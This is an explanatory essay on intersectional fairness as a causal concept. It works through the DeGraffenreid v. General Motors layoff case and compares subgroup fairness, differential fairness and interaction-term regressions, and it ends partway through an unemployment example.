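# Intersectional fairness as a causal concept: how it differs from merging sensitive attributes or adding interaction terms

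## A layoff case and the causal terms needed to describe it

Intersectional fairness is a standard for decisions about people, including decisions that software makes or informs. A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as race, gender or age, with respect to which a decision should be fair. An intersectional group consists of people who share a combination of these attributes, such as Black women. The standard requires fairness to intersectional groups as well as to women and to Black people considered separately. This is an additional requirement because women can pass a hiring test at the same rate as men, and Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, even when most Black women fail it.

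One common remedy treats each combination of attributes as a separate group and compares the groups. Another adds a term to a statistical model so that the association between gender and the outcome can differ by race. *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) proposes specifying how each attribute causes the outcome, and through which intermediate variables, then deciding which of those causal paths a fair decision may rely on.

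The idea of intersectionality came to computer science from American employment law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, developed it from three suits that Black women had brought against their employers. The first, DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, is a good case for introducing the causal terms because a written rule determined who was laid off and the plant's hiring history is largely undisputed.

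### The case

Five Black women sued General Motors and their union, the United Automobile Workers, over a layoff at the St. Louis assembly plant. The hiring record appears in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. Until 1 May 1970 the company kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where they could go home after nine hours without disrupting production. It blamed state laws that capped women's working hours and barred them from work around moving machinery. Some women worked in the cushion room in those years, making seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. The company then hired six Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

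A recession followed. In January 1974 General Motors cut the plant's workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, and its contract with the union prescribed "last hired, first fired". The cut reached workers hired after 24 May 1968. The plant lost about a quarter of its workers and every Black woman in production; only the janitor stayed. (Crenshaw's retelling has the company hiring no Black women before 1964, which is looser than the appeals court's account. The door stayed all but shut until 1970.)

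In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled without a trial against the women, who had sued as Black women. He wrote that the suit might state a case of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", because a combination would amount to a "super-remedy" that Congress never intended. He also worried that allowing the combined claim would lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

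The judge then considered the sex and race claims separately. He reasoned that General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so its seniority system could not be perpetuating past discrimination against women, and that Missouri law excused the limits on where they worked. He found the race claim viable but wanted it joined to another suit against the company, and he dismissed it when the judge in that suit refused. Oddly, the plaintiffs lost their sex discrimination claim because white women had jobs in the cushion room, even though the plaintiffs had no such jobs themselves.

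### Crenshaw's reading

Crenshaw argued that courts had defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men, so Black women were protected only when their experience matched that of one of these groups. She traced this to a "but for" test, under which a plaintiff shows that she would have fared well but for her sex, or but for her race. The test suits people with a single disadvantage, which Crenshaw illustrated with a basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, those with the most disadvantages at the bottom, and only the top layer can reach a hatch in the ceiling. She answered the fear of endless new classes by pointing out that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, and that she knew of no court that had rejected such a claim for that reason.

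Her second case, Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, complicates any simple remedy. Moore alleged discrimination in promotion. From 1976 to 1979, white men held 70 to 77 percent of the company's first-level supervisory posts, and Black women held 0 to 2.2 percent. The Ninth Circuit refused to let Moore represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She could therefore use statistics only on Black women, which the court narrowed further to those qualified for the posts. It added that, even on her own assumptions, promoting two Black women would have closed the gap, so it saw no proof of discriminatory impact. Unlike the judge in DeGraffenreid, the Moore court recognized Black women as a group, but it considered only that group, which was too small to prove discrimination.

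Crenshaw anticipated the charge of inconsistency. She answered that discrimination can reach Black women in several ways. It can reach them as it reaches white women, as it reaches Black men, as the combined effect of both, or in a form directed at Black women as such, which cannot be obtained by adding the first two together. Her best-known image makes this point about causes by describing a traffic accident at an intersection, where cars may have come from one direction or from all of them, and where investigators cannot always tell from the skid marks which driver did the damage. She also held that including Black women "within an already established analytical structure" could not solve the problem. She did not supply a formal structure to replace it, and causal modelling is one candidate.

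### The layoff as a causal graph

Let G = 1 if a person is a woman and R = 1 if the person is Black. Let X be the date of hire, and let Y = 1 if the person lost the job in January 1974. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. G and R each have an arrow to X, because the plant's practices towards women, and towards Black women in particular, governed when a person could be hired. The arrow from X to Y represents the contract. There is no direct arrow from G or R to Y, because the layoff rule did not refer to either. Date of hire is therefore a mediator, a variable through which an attribute affects the outcome.

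A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation that produces each variable from its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. Two equations suffice here:

X = f(G, R, e)

Y = 1 if X falls after 24 May 1968, and Y = 0 otherwise.

The error term e covers everything else that affected a person's hiring date, especially when they applied. The second equation needs no error term because the contract set the rule it describes. The equation does treat the cut-off as fixed, although it depended on how many jobs the company wanted to shed and on everyone else's hiring dates. If General Motors had hired Black women all along, the cut-off would have been different and other people would have lost their jobs. This simplification matters little for a question about one worker.

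A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken had some cause of it been different. The plaintiffs' case rested on several counterfactuals. Emma DeGraffenreid, who started at the plant on 12 June 1973 and lost her job on 15 January 1974, asserted that she would have applied in 1965 but for the company's discrimination. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard three steps for computing a counterfactual, which come from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The first, abduction, is to infer the person's error term from what is known about her, which here means inferring when she would have applied if the plant had been open to her. The second, action, is to replace the actual values of race and gender with others, such as those of a white man. The third, prediction, is to run the equations again. If she would have applied in 1965 and got the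 job soon after, X falls well before the cut-off and Y changes from 1 to 0.

The reliability of the computation depends on its first step, abduction. The district judge dismissed the statements about earlier applications as "conclusory allegations". In causal terms, he refused to accept the plaintiffs' abduction. He had some reason for caution, because nobody can observe an application that was never made. But the company's own exclusion of women prevented that evidence from existing. DeGraffenreid did apply in 1968, though her application could have come before or after the May cut-off.

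Counterfactuals also give exact meaning to direct and indirect effects. Write Y(a, X(b)) for the outcome of a person whom the layoff rule treats as having attributes a, but whose date of hire is the one he or she would have had with attributes b. Let 11 stand for a Black woman and 00 for a white man. Following the definitions in Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, though for one person where theirs compare probabilities:

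direct effect = Y(11, X(00)) - Y(00, X(00))

indirect effect = Y(00, X(11)) - Y(00, X(00)).

On DeGraffenreid's account of herself, the direct effect is 0 - 0 = 0, because with an early hiring date she would keep her job under the rule whatever her race and gender. The indirect effect is 1 - 0 = 1, because a white man with her actual hiring date would lose his job. All of the harm therefore came through the date of hire. Rho and colleagues distinguish both effects from a spurious one, which arises when a third factor influences both the attribute and the outcome. Their example is birthplace, which can be related to race and to a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending.

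A path-specific effect is the part of an attribute's effect that travels along chosen causal routes only. To illustrate, we add two variables before X: whether a person had access to the assembly line and whether they had access to the cushion room. Before 1970, the line was closed to women because of their gender, and the cushion room was closed to Black women because of their race. To isolate the cushion-room route, we change access to that room as the attribute would change it and leave access to the line as it was. For simplicity, we assume that access guaranteed a job. A white woman who applied in 1965 could work only in the cushion room. If it had been closed to her, as it was to Black women, she would have had to wait until 1970 for a job and would have lost it in 1974. Closing the cushion room to a white man would have had no effect because he could still work on the line, so the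 harm from losing access to one job depended on having access to the other.

The routes also had different possible excuses. State limits on hours and machinery might explain the absence of women from the line, but they could not explain why there were no Black women in a room where other women already worked.

The layoff is an easy case in one respect, because a contract specified the last equation. For most decisions, an analyst has to estimate every equation from data. Rho and colleagues stress that even with a correct graph, the data often give only a range for a counterfactual quantity, not a single figure.

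### Which routes a fair decision may use

Kusner and colleagues turned counterfactuals into a fairness criterion. A prediction or decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same, with the same probability, had he or she belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, with A for the sensitive attributes, x for the person's other observed traits and D for the decision,

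P(D(a) = d | x, A = a) = P(D(b) = d | x, A = a)

for every decision d and every alternative b. A may hold race and gender together, so the definition already covers intersectional groups. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use only variables that the sensitive attributes do not cause. Leaving the attributes out of the formula is not enough. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also prefer red cars, without driving any worse, they pay more, although the insurer never looks at race. The General Motors rule has the same defect on a larger scale: it made no mention of race or gender, and it fails the criterion because both had shaped the hiring dates it used.

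One objection is that the causal apparatus adds very little. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, a much simpler criterion that requires each group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate, and that any algorithm that satisfies parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects this equivalence. Rosenblatt's first claim needs the assumption that background factors are distributed alike across groups. If they are, and a score depends only on them, the groups will have equal scores on average. The argument also concerns the strict criterion, which forbids every causal route from attribute to decision. If some routes are permitted,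 group rates may legitimately differ, and equal rates are no longer enough to determine whether a decision is fair.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, offered a way to permit them. They call a variable resolving if a sensitive attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some causal route leads to it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments; after adjustment for department, their rate was slightly higher. These figures show no discrimination against women if we accept choice of department as resolving, but they don't rule it out if we think the choice itself reflects unfair pressure.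 Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that no criterion based on observed data alone can determine in general whether unresolved discrimination is present, because two different causal graphs can generate identical data.

Whether the layoff counts as discriminatory depends entirely on whether we treat date of hire as a resolving mediator. If we do, it blocks every path from race and gender to the layoff, and no unresolved discrimination remains. If we don't, the whole effect of race and gender on the layoff counts as unresolved discrimination.

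American law had in practice already made the choice. Section 703(h) of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, allows employers to treat workers differently under a "bona fide" seniority system, provided the differences do not result from an intention to discriminate. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted this section in Teamsters v. United States (1977), a case about a trucking company that had kept Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of long-distance driving. A driver who later transferred to such a job started at the bottom of the seniority list. The Court gave the example of a Black driver, qualified in 1958 but admitted only in 1971, who would remain permanently junior to the white drivers hired in between. It conceded that the system worked to "carry the effects of the earlier discrimination into the present" and would probably have been unlawful without section 703(h),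 but upheld it because Congress had meant to protect existing seniority rights. During the Senate debate, a supporter of the bill had explained that an employer could dismiss a Black worker first for being the last hired, as long as race was not the reason, which treats the date of hire as a sufficient justification regardless of what caused it.

Kilbertus and colleagues' definition fits imperfectly, because Congress did not regard the old exclusions as innocent; it only allowed employers to go on relying on their results. Yang and colleagues' description of a resolving mediator, as a legitimate basis for decisions even where it produces disparities, fits better. The protection also has limits. A worker who proves discrimination that took place after the Act came into force can obtain retroactive seniority, dating from when they should have had the job. In the terms used above, the court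 replaces the actual value of X with its counterfactual value and then applies the seniority rule. But in United Air Lines v. Evans, decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court denied relief where nobody had filed a charge in time, and the first charges against General Motors date from August 1974, four years after it opened the line to women. The Court later extended section 703(h) to seniority systems adopted after the Act, in American Tobacco v. Patterson (1982).

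The Supreme Court decided Teamsters and Evans while the DeGraffenreid appeal was pending, and those rulings determined the outcome of the challenge to the seniority system. The Eighth Circuit said it did not "subscribe entirely" to the district judge's reasoning, upheld part of his judgment on grounds he had not considered, and sent part of the case back. Other courts soon accepted that Title VII protects Black women as a distinct group; Crenshaw cites a 1980 Fifth Circuit decision.

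A finer list of groups that included Black women would have answered the district judge, because it would have shown that a layoff of a quarter of the plant removed all of them from production. It would not have answered the appeals court, which upheld the seniority system on a ground that holds however finely one divides the workforce. To contest that ground, the plaintiffs had to argue about what produced the hiring dates and whether an employer may rely on them. A mediator might also be acceptable with respect to gender but unacceptable with respect to race, as the excuses offered for the assembly line and the cushion room suggest. The case therefore raises the question of whether fairness to Black women requires only a finer list of groups or also an account of causes.

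## Merging attributes into one category

A product category is a single variable with one value for each combination of the original attributes. For gender and race, as coded above, it has four values: Black woman, white woman, Black man and white man. These are the finer groups that the district judge in DeGraffenreid refused to recognize.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of why such a list is necessary. A population consists of equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a rule accepts all the Black men, all the white women and nobody else. The rule accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so a test of either attribute alone shows no disparity, yet the acceptance rate for Black women is 0%.

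Single-attribute rates hide this because each of them averages over two groups. If the four groups are equal in size, equal rates for both genders and both races guarantee only that Black women have the same acceptance rate as white men, and white women the same rate as Black men. The two pairs can still differ by any amount. If the groups differ in size, Black women alone can have the lowest rate. Suppose 1,000 applicants include 400 white men, 400 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women, and the rule accepts 144 of the white men, 240 of the white women, 96 of the Black men and none of the Black women. Women, men, Black applicants and white applicants then all have an acceptance rate of 48%.

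Kearns and colleagues found similar gaps when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), tests from 2019 showed that common methods meant to produce fairness often satisfied the constraint for each attribute but left substantial violations for intersectional groups. In other cases, checking one attribute at a time reveals a gap but understates its size. *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) cites a test of three companies' face recognition software by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The error rates were at most 0.3% for white men, 1.7 to 7.1% for white women, 0.7 to 12% for Black men and 20.8 to 34.7% for Black women.

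### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues turned the idea into a measure called subgroup fairness. For a group g, let α(g) be its share of the population and β(g) the distance between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A rule satisfies the standard at level γ if

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

for every group on a chosen list. In the example with four equal groups, Black women make up 0.25 of the population and their rate is 0.5 below the average, so their weighted gap is 0.125 and the rule fails at any stricter γ. For women as a whole the weighted gap is 0. A second version compares false positive rates, the share of people who receive a positive prediction among those whose true label is negative.

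The list of groups can go well beyond a product category. It may include every group defined by some combination of attributes, such as Black women or disabled Black women. It may also include groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes. Kearns and colleagues used groups of this kind, built from 18 attributes, in a test on crime data. The list can't include every possible group, because someone could then define a group afterwards as the people a classifier misjudged, and any imperfect classifier would be unfair to that group.

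With a long list of groups, even checking whether a rule is fair is hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to predicting the rule's decisions from the protected attributes alone, which is a known learning problem. If some simple formula in race, gender and age predicts the decisions better than chance, the people it picks out, or everyone else, form a group with an unusual acceptance rate. In the worst case no efficient algorithm solves this problem, but ordinary learning methods often do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues therefore train a classifier through a game in which one player proposes classifiers and the other looks for the group with the largest fairness violation.

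If a rule passes, no sizeable group on the list is far from the average. A small group still can be, because Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's size. They do this because a sample can't reliably show the acceptance rate of a tiny group, but it can give good estimates of the weighted gaps for a great many groups at once. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, objected that this gives too little weight to minorities, the people an intersectional standard should protect. They imagine a rule that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the two groups are almost equal in size, the weighted gap is about 0.175. If the minority makes up 1% of the population, the weighted gap falls to about 0.007, although the rule still accepts only 10% of the minority.

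### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues proposed a measure without the weight. A decision process is differentially fair at level ε if, for every outcome d and every pair of combined groups s and t,

e^(-ε) ≤ P(D = d | s) / P(D = d | t) ≤ e^ε.

A value of 0 means all groups have the same chances, and larger values allow larger ratios between groups' chances. The measure extends the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.223. The formula is adapted from differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data, and it also limits how much an outsider can infer about someone's race or gender from the decision.

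Their worked example concerns admissions to an imaginary university, with counts that they adapted from data on treatments for kidney stones.

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

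The largest ratio is between rejection rates. The university rejects 31.3% of applicants of race 2 and gender B but only 6.9% of those of race 1 and gender A. The first rate is 4.53 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 4.53 gives ε = 1.511. For gender alone ε is 0.233, and for race alone it is 0.867. Gender and race each pass the four-fifths rule, because the lower admission rate is 94% of the higher one for gender and 82% for race. The combined groups fail it, because the lowest admission rate is 74% of the highest.

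In the table, gender A has a higher admission rate than gender B within each race but a lower rate overall, because three quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which the university admits less often. Someone who tested gender alone would wrongly conclude that gender A is disadvantaged.

A process that meets the standard for the combined groups also meets it for each attribute separately, because the rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women and so lies between them. Subgroup fairness lacks this property. The weighted gaps for Black women and white women can each fall just within the limit but add up to a gap for women that exceeds it, so an analyst has to include women as a separate group to check.

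Foulds and colleagues tested their measure on US census data. An ordinary classifier had an ε of 1.646 and was right 83.9% of the time. When they trained one with the four-fifths threshold as its target, ε fell to 0.379 and accuracy to 82.3%. Those values of ε come from the classifiers' predicted probabilities. For their final yes-or-no decisions, ε fell only from 2.115 to 1.676, which still allows one group to be more than five times as likely as another to receive some outcome.

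*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) presents multicalibration, which guarantees accuracy instead of equal outcomes. If a lender gives some people in a group a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them should in fact repay. This should hold for every large enough group that a computation of limited complexity can identify. Multicalibration prevents a lender from giving everyone in a poor community the same low score and so overlooking those who would repay. It does not correct for injustice that has already affected who can repay.

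### Small groups

The district judge feared that new protected classes would multiply without end. Merging attributes also multiplies groups, which creates a sample-size problem. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts the groups that a European audit might face. Three two-valued attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 groups, even without age. Many of these groups would have hardly any members in a dataset, and a classifier's accuracy on a group of one can only be 0% or 100%.

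Himmelreich and colleagues set three conditions for a usable measure. "Minimal justice" means that the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others, especially not for groups that already suffer injustice. "Consistent conceptualization" means that the formula must apply one idea of fairness without exceptions. "Incentive compatibility" means that an organization cannot improve its score by collecting less data or making predictions it knows are wrong.

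Subgroup fairness does badly by these conditions. If γ is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population has no protection, because its weighted gap stays below 0.01 even when the classifier is wrong about every member and right about everyone else. More data can also make a classifier look worse. Suppose its accuracy is 15% for one group and 85% overall. If 1% of the data comes from that group, the weighted gap is 0.007. If more data raises the group's share to 20% and neither accuracy changes, the gap becomes 0.14.

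To test this, Himmelreich and colleagues added members of small groups to datasets step by step. In two of the four datasets they describe in detail, measured unfairness rose for every small group. In the other two, it rose at least initially for nearly all of them. When the whole sample grew in proportion, measured unfairness held steady or tended to fall. The perverse incentive therefore applies to collecting more data on small groups specifically, which is what anyone worried about those groups would want to do.

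Differential fairness avoids the lower standard for minorities, but it has to compare rates that may rest on a handful of people. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest giving up equality and asking whether every group gets accuracy of at least some level c. For a group with n members and measured accuracy m, they compute the range

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 - m)/n).

An optimist, who presumes the classifier is fair until the data show otherwise, uses the upper end of the range, while a pessimist uses the lower end. In either case, the group with the lowest figure determines the score. One of their credit datasets contains only two divorced or separated men aged 25 or under, with a measured accuracy of 67%. The range for this group runs from 12% to above 100%, so the data are compatible with almost any treatment of such men.

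Himmelreich and colleagues found that, on 18 datasets, both scores tended to rise as they added data on the group that determined the score. They wanted the scores to reward adding data in this way. The rise in the optimist's score was mildly surprising, since more data can reveal a failure that an optimist could previously assume did not exist. I would not rely heavily on this result, because they measured accuracy partly on people in the models' training data.

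### Where the dividing stops

Kong thinks combined groups have a more basic problem than small samples. She says most computer science research treats intersectional fairness as equality of some statistic across such groups, which leads to a dilemma. If every attribute counts, 30 two-valued attributes produce more than a billion groups, and the division ends only when each group is a single person. At that point, fairness means equality between individuals, which has no particular connection to racism or sexism. If the analyst stops earlier, someone has to choose which groups count, and an arbitrary choice brings back the problem that Kearns and colleagues called gerrymandering.

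Kearns and colleagues only consider groups that are large enough, and simple enough to describe, for the data to support a judgment about them. Kong replies that a group may be rare in the data because of the oppression that the measure should detect. The data may not even have a category for it. She cites Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of airport body scanners whose operators must select "male" or "female". Nobody can compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers if the system doesn't record who is nonbinary. Kong also rejects limiting the attributes to those that the law protects, since American discrimination law was late to cover sexual orientation.

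I think the second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. Some limit is unavoidable, as the group of misjudged people shows, and a limit isn't arbitrary if there is a good reason for it. Kong's hiring example suggests where to look for one. At an imaginary company, few Asian women have succeeded, and few Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from West Coast universities have succeeded either. She asks whether the men's record might be a coincidence while the women's results from discrimination. If so, there is a reason to protect the women and not this group of men. But that reason depends on why each group did badly, which can't be determined from their success rates.

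Kong also argues that Black women suffer because of racism and sexism as social structures, so dividing people more finely by identity misses the cause. She denies, too, that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy department. If it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, and the field still has very few Black women. Kong would allow the department to admit two or all three of the women. She calls the literature's prevailing sense of fairness weak and contrasts it with a strong sense that requires more than removing bias. Whether equal rates are fair depends partly on how the applicant pool came to have its makeup, and this objection doesn't depend on accepting her admissions policy, which many people will reject.

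### What group rates leave out

Subgroup fairness uses each group's size and its rate of acceptance or error, while differential fairness uses only each group's outcome rates. Two employers with the same figures therefore get the same result, even if one rejects Black women for being Black women and the other uses a strength test that many of them fail. Multicalibration compares predictions with actual outcomes, but it doesn't identify the causes of those outcomes either.

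This is partly deliberate. For Kearns and colleagues, one attraction of statistical definitions is that an auditor can check them without making assumptions about the population. The auditor needs only the protected attributes, the decisions and, for error rates, the true outcomes, and may not know what other information the decision-maker used. At General Motors, such an auditor could not have distinguished the seniority rule from a manager who singled out Black women.

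Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not determine whether a gap comes from discrimination or systemic disadvantage. They defend equal outcomes with the causal assumption that differences in measured merit between groups largely reflect unfair treatment. For cases where another variable legitimately explains a gap, they offer a version that compares groups within each value of that variable, such as within each university department. They call the variable a confounder, but it is a mediator in the terms used here, because group membership influences which department people apply to.

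The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one department admits 80% of its applicants and another 10%, whatever their gender, while 90% of men apply to the first and 90% of women to the second. Within departments ε is 0, yet the university admits 73% of men and 17% of women. This case is a counterexample to Foulds and colleagues' theorem that fairness within departments guarantees the same level of fairness overall. As in the Berkeley case, the right conclusion depends on whether choice of department is a resolving mediator.

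Yang and colleagues object to merging attributes, but they describe who does it somewhat inaccurately. The 2021 version of their paper says that intersectionality in their framework is more than merging attributes into a product category or including interaction terms, "as was done in recent work". It cites Kearns and colleagues, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and a 2019 paper by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou on multiaccuracy, a method for correcting a finished classifier. The 2020 preprint, *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich), cited the same papers only for seeking guarantees across intersectional subgroups, which is the safer description. Kearns and colleagues do cover merged categories, but as one case of a much wider class of groups, and their definition involves no interaction terms. The 2021 description fits Hébert-Johnson and colleagues even less well,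 since their groups need not refer to sensitive attributes at all. The clearest case of merging is differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues define directly on combinations of attributes. Yang and colleagues cite that paper separately, for its connection to privacy.

Despite the inaccurate citation, the contrast Yang and colleagues draw still holds, because none of the measures above represents how an attribute produces an outcome. They also concede that when all the attributes are categorical, a single product variable can replace the attributes in their equations, just as it can replace a full set of interaction terms in a regression. They keep gender and race separate because each may affect a mediator differently, and a mediator may be resolving for only one of them.

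## Adding interaction terms

The other common remedy adds an interaction term, the product of two attributes, to a regression. Gender and race remain separate variables, so the remedy looks less drastic than merging them. With two yes-or-no attributes, though, it is the same remedy written differently. The regression is

E[Y | G, R] = b0 + b1 × G + b2 × R + b3 × G × R.

The left side is the average outcome among people with given values of G and R. The product G × R equals 1 for Black women and 0 for everyone else.

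### Four coefficients and four means

Putting in the values of G and R gives the average for each group.

| Group | G | R | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 | Y00 = b0 |
| White women | 1 | 0 | Y10 = b0 + b1 |
| Black men | 0 | 1 | Y01 = b0 + b2 |
| Black women | 1 | 1 | Y11 = b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 |

The equations also run backwards:

b0 = Y00

b1 = Y10 - Y00

b2 = Y01 - Y00

b3 = Y11 - Y10 - Y01 + Y00.

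The four averages and the four coefficients determine each other, so the regression contains exactly the same information as a product category. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, where a rule accepts all Black men, all white women and nobody else, the coefficients are 0, 1, 1 and -2. Without the product term, and with groups of equal size, the best-fitting regression predicts a 50% chance of acceptance for everyone, including the Black women whom the rule always rejects.

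The coefficient b1 compares white women with white men, though analysts often misread it as the effect of gender, and b2 compares Black men with white men. In Crenshaw's account, courts used these same comparisons to define sex and race discrimination. The coefficient b3 captures any remaining difference for Black women that b1 and b2 don't account for.

Merging attributes draws attention to the joint contrast, Y11 - Y00, which equals b1 + b2 + b3, while adding an interaction term draws attention to b3 alone, the interaction contrast. In Foulds and colleagues' imaginary university, applicants of race 2 and gender B have an admission rate 24.3 points below that of race 1 and gender A. The gap splits into -6.4 points for gender, -20.1 for race and +2.2 for the interaction. An auditor who checked only the interaction would find a small positive number for the group with the lowest admission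 rate, which could seem reassuring.

The interaction estimate of +2.2 points is small and also very uncertain. It combines four averages, each with its own sampling error, and the smallest group usually contributes the most error. If the university's 700 applicants were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about -11 to +15 points. Even with four groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the overall gap between women and men. A study therefore needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as that gap, and sixteen times as many to detect one half as large.

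### More attributes, and numeric ones

Adding interaction terms is equivalent to merging the attributes only if the regression has a coefficient for every group. Three yes-or-no attributes make eight groups, but a regression with an intercept, three single terms and three products of pairs has only seven coefficients. Suppose the attributes are being Black, being a woman and being disabled, the eight groups are equal in size, and a rule accepts people who have none or exactly two of these traits. The acceptance rate is then 50% for every combination of any two attributes, so the regression predicts 50% for disabled Black women, although the rule rejects all of them. The regression can show this rejection only if it also includes the product of all three attributes.

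An analyst can include every possible product of the attributes. Leckie (2025) explains in *The statistical advantages of multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* that such a model gives each group the average of its own members, and that its many coefficients soon start to fit chance variation in the sample. Researchers who use interactions often include just one, between two attributes. For the European audit with 2,592 groups, the full model needs 2,592 coefficients, and a model that stops at pairwise interactions needs 217. The smaller model is statistically convenient, but it makes the strong assumption that no combination of three or more traits matters to discrimination beyond what its pairs predict.

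The two remedies differ further when an attribute is numeric. With age A in place of race, the regression models the gap between women and men as b1 + b3 × A, a straight line. Here b1 is the gap at age zero, unless the analyst counts age from a more useful starting point. If an employer turns away women in their thirties but treats everyone else alike, and the applicants' ages are spread evenly on either side of that decade, b3 will be close to zero. Merging ages into bands would expose the practice if the bands fell in the right places, but it would treat everyone within a band as the same age.

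Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, offer a measure that needs neither bands nor a straight line. If the attributes are independent of each other, the variance of any score that depends on them splits into parts:

V = V_G + V_R + V_GR.

V_G is the variance due to gender alone, V_R is the variance due to race alone, and V_GR is the remaining variance, which is due to their combination. More attributes add more parts, up to one for all of them jointly. For example, if a score is the product of two independent inputs that each average zero, their combination accounts for all the variance and neither input accounts for any alone. The rule that accepts only Black men and white women fits this example if gender and race are recoded as -1 and 1.

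The measure has costs for an intersectional audit. Squaring removes the sign, so V_GR does not indicate who comes off worse. It also depends on group size. For two yes-or-no attributes, where a share p of the population are women and a share q are Black,

V_GR = b3² × p(1 - p) × q(1 - q).

With the same b3, V_GR is about 25 times smaller when Black people make up 1% of the population than when they make up half. Subgroup fairness has a similar weakness.

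### The choice of scale

Whether two attributes interact depends on whether the analyst measures differences on an additive or a multiplicative scale. Suppose 5% of white men, 10% of white women, 10% of Black men and 20% of Black women lose their jobs. On the additive scale, being a woman adds 5 points among white workers and being Black adds 5 points among men, so without an interaction Black women's risk would be 15%. Their actual risk is 20%, so the interaction contrast is +5 points. On the multiplicative scale, each attribute doubles the risk, so there is no interaction, because 5% × 2 × 2 equals Black women's actual risk of 20%.

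Both calculations use the same data. A regression on the logarithm of the risk gives the multiplicative answer, because adding logarithms multiplies the risks. Logistic regression, the most common model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds instead and gives a third answer, a slight positive interaction. The odds for Black women are about 7% higher than the two single odds ratios predict. The result also depends on whether the outcome is losing a job or keeping one. The rates of keeping a job are 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%, and these interact on the multiplicative scale, although the rates of losing one do not.

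The disagreement is built in. The risk that the multiplicative scale predicts for Black women exceeds the additive prediction by

(Y10 - Y00) × (Y01 - Y00) / Y00.

This is zero only if at least one attribute makes no difference by itself. If both attributes make a difference, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. In the example, any risk between 15% and 20% for Black women would be a positive interaction on one scale and a negative one on the other.

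There is a good case for using the additive scale in policy, because it shows how many people are affected. If an employer removed whatever raises women's risk of losing their jobs, the rate would fall from 10% to 5% for white women and from 20% to 10% for Black women. That would save 50 jobs per thousand white women and 100 per thousand Black women, but the two effects would look the same on the multiplicative scale because both risks are halved.

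### Unemployment and wages

In *Disparities at the intersection of marginalized groups*, Jackson, Williams and VanderWeele (2016) used the additive scale to break down a joint gap in unemployment. They compared Black and white men in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, an American survey that follows people from youth into adulthood, and divided both groups by the socioeconomic status of the families they grew up in. The two attributes are therefore race and childhood class instead of race and gender.

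| | High childhood status | Low childhood status |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Black men | 12.0% | 19.9% |

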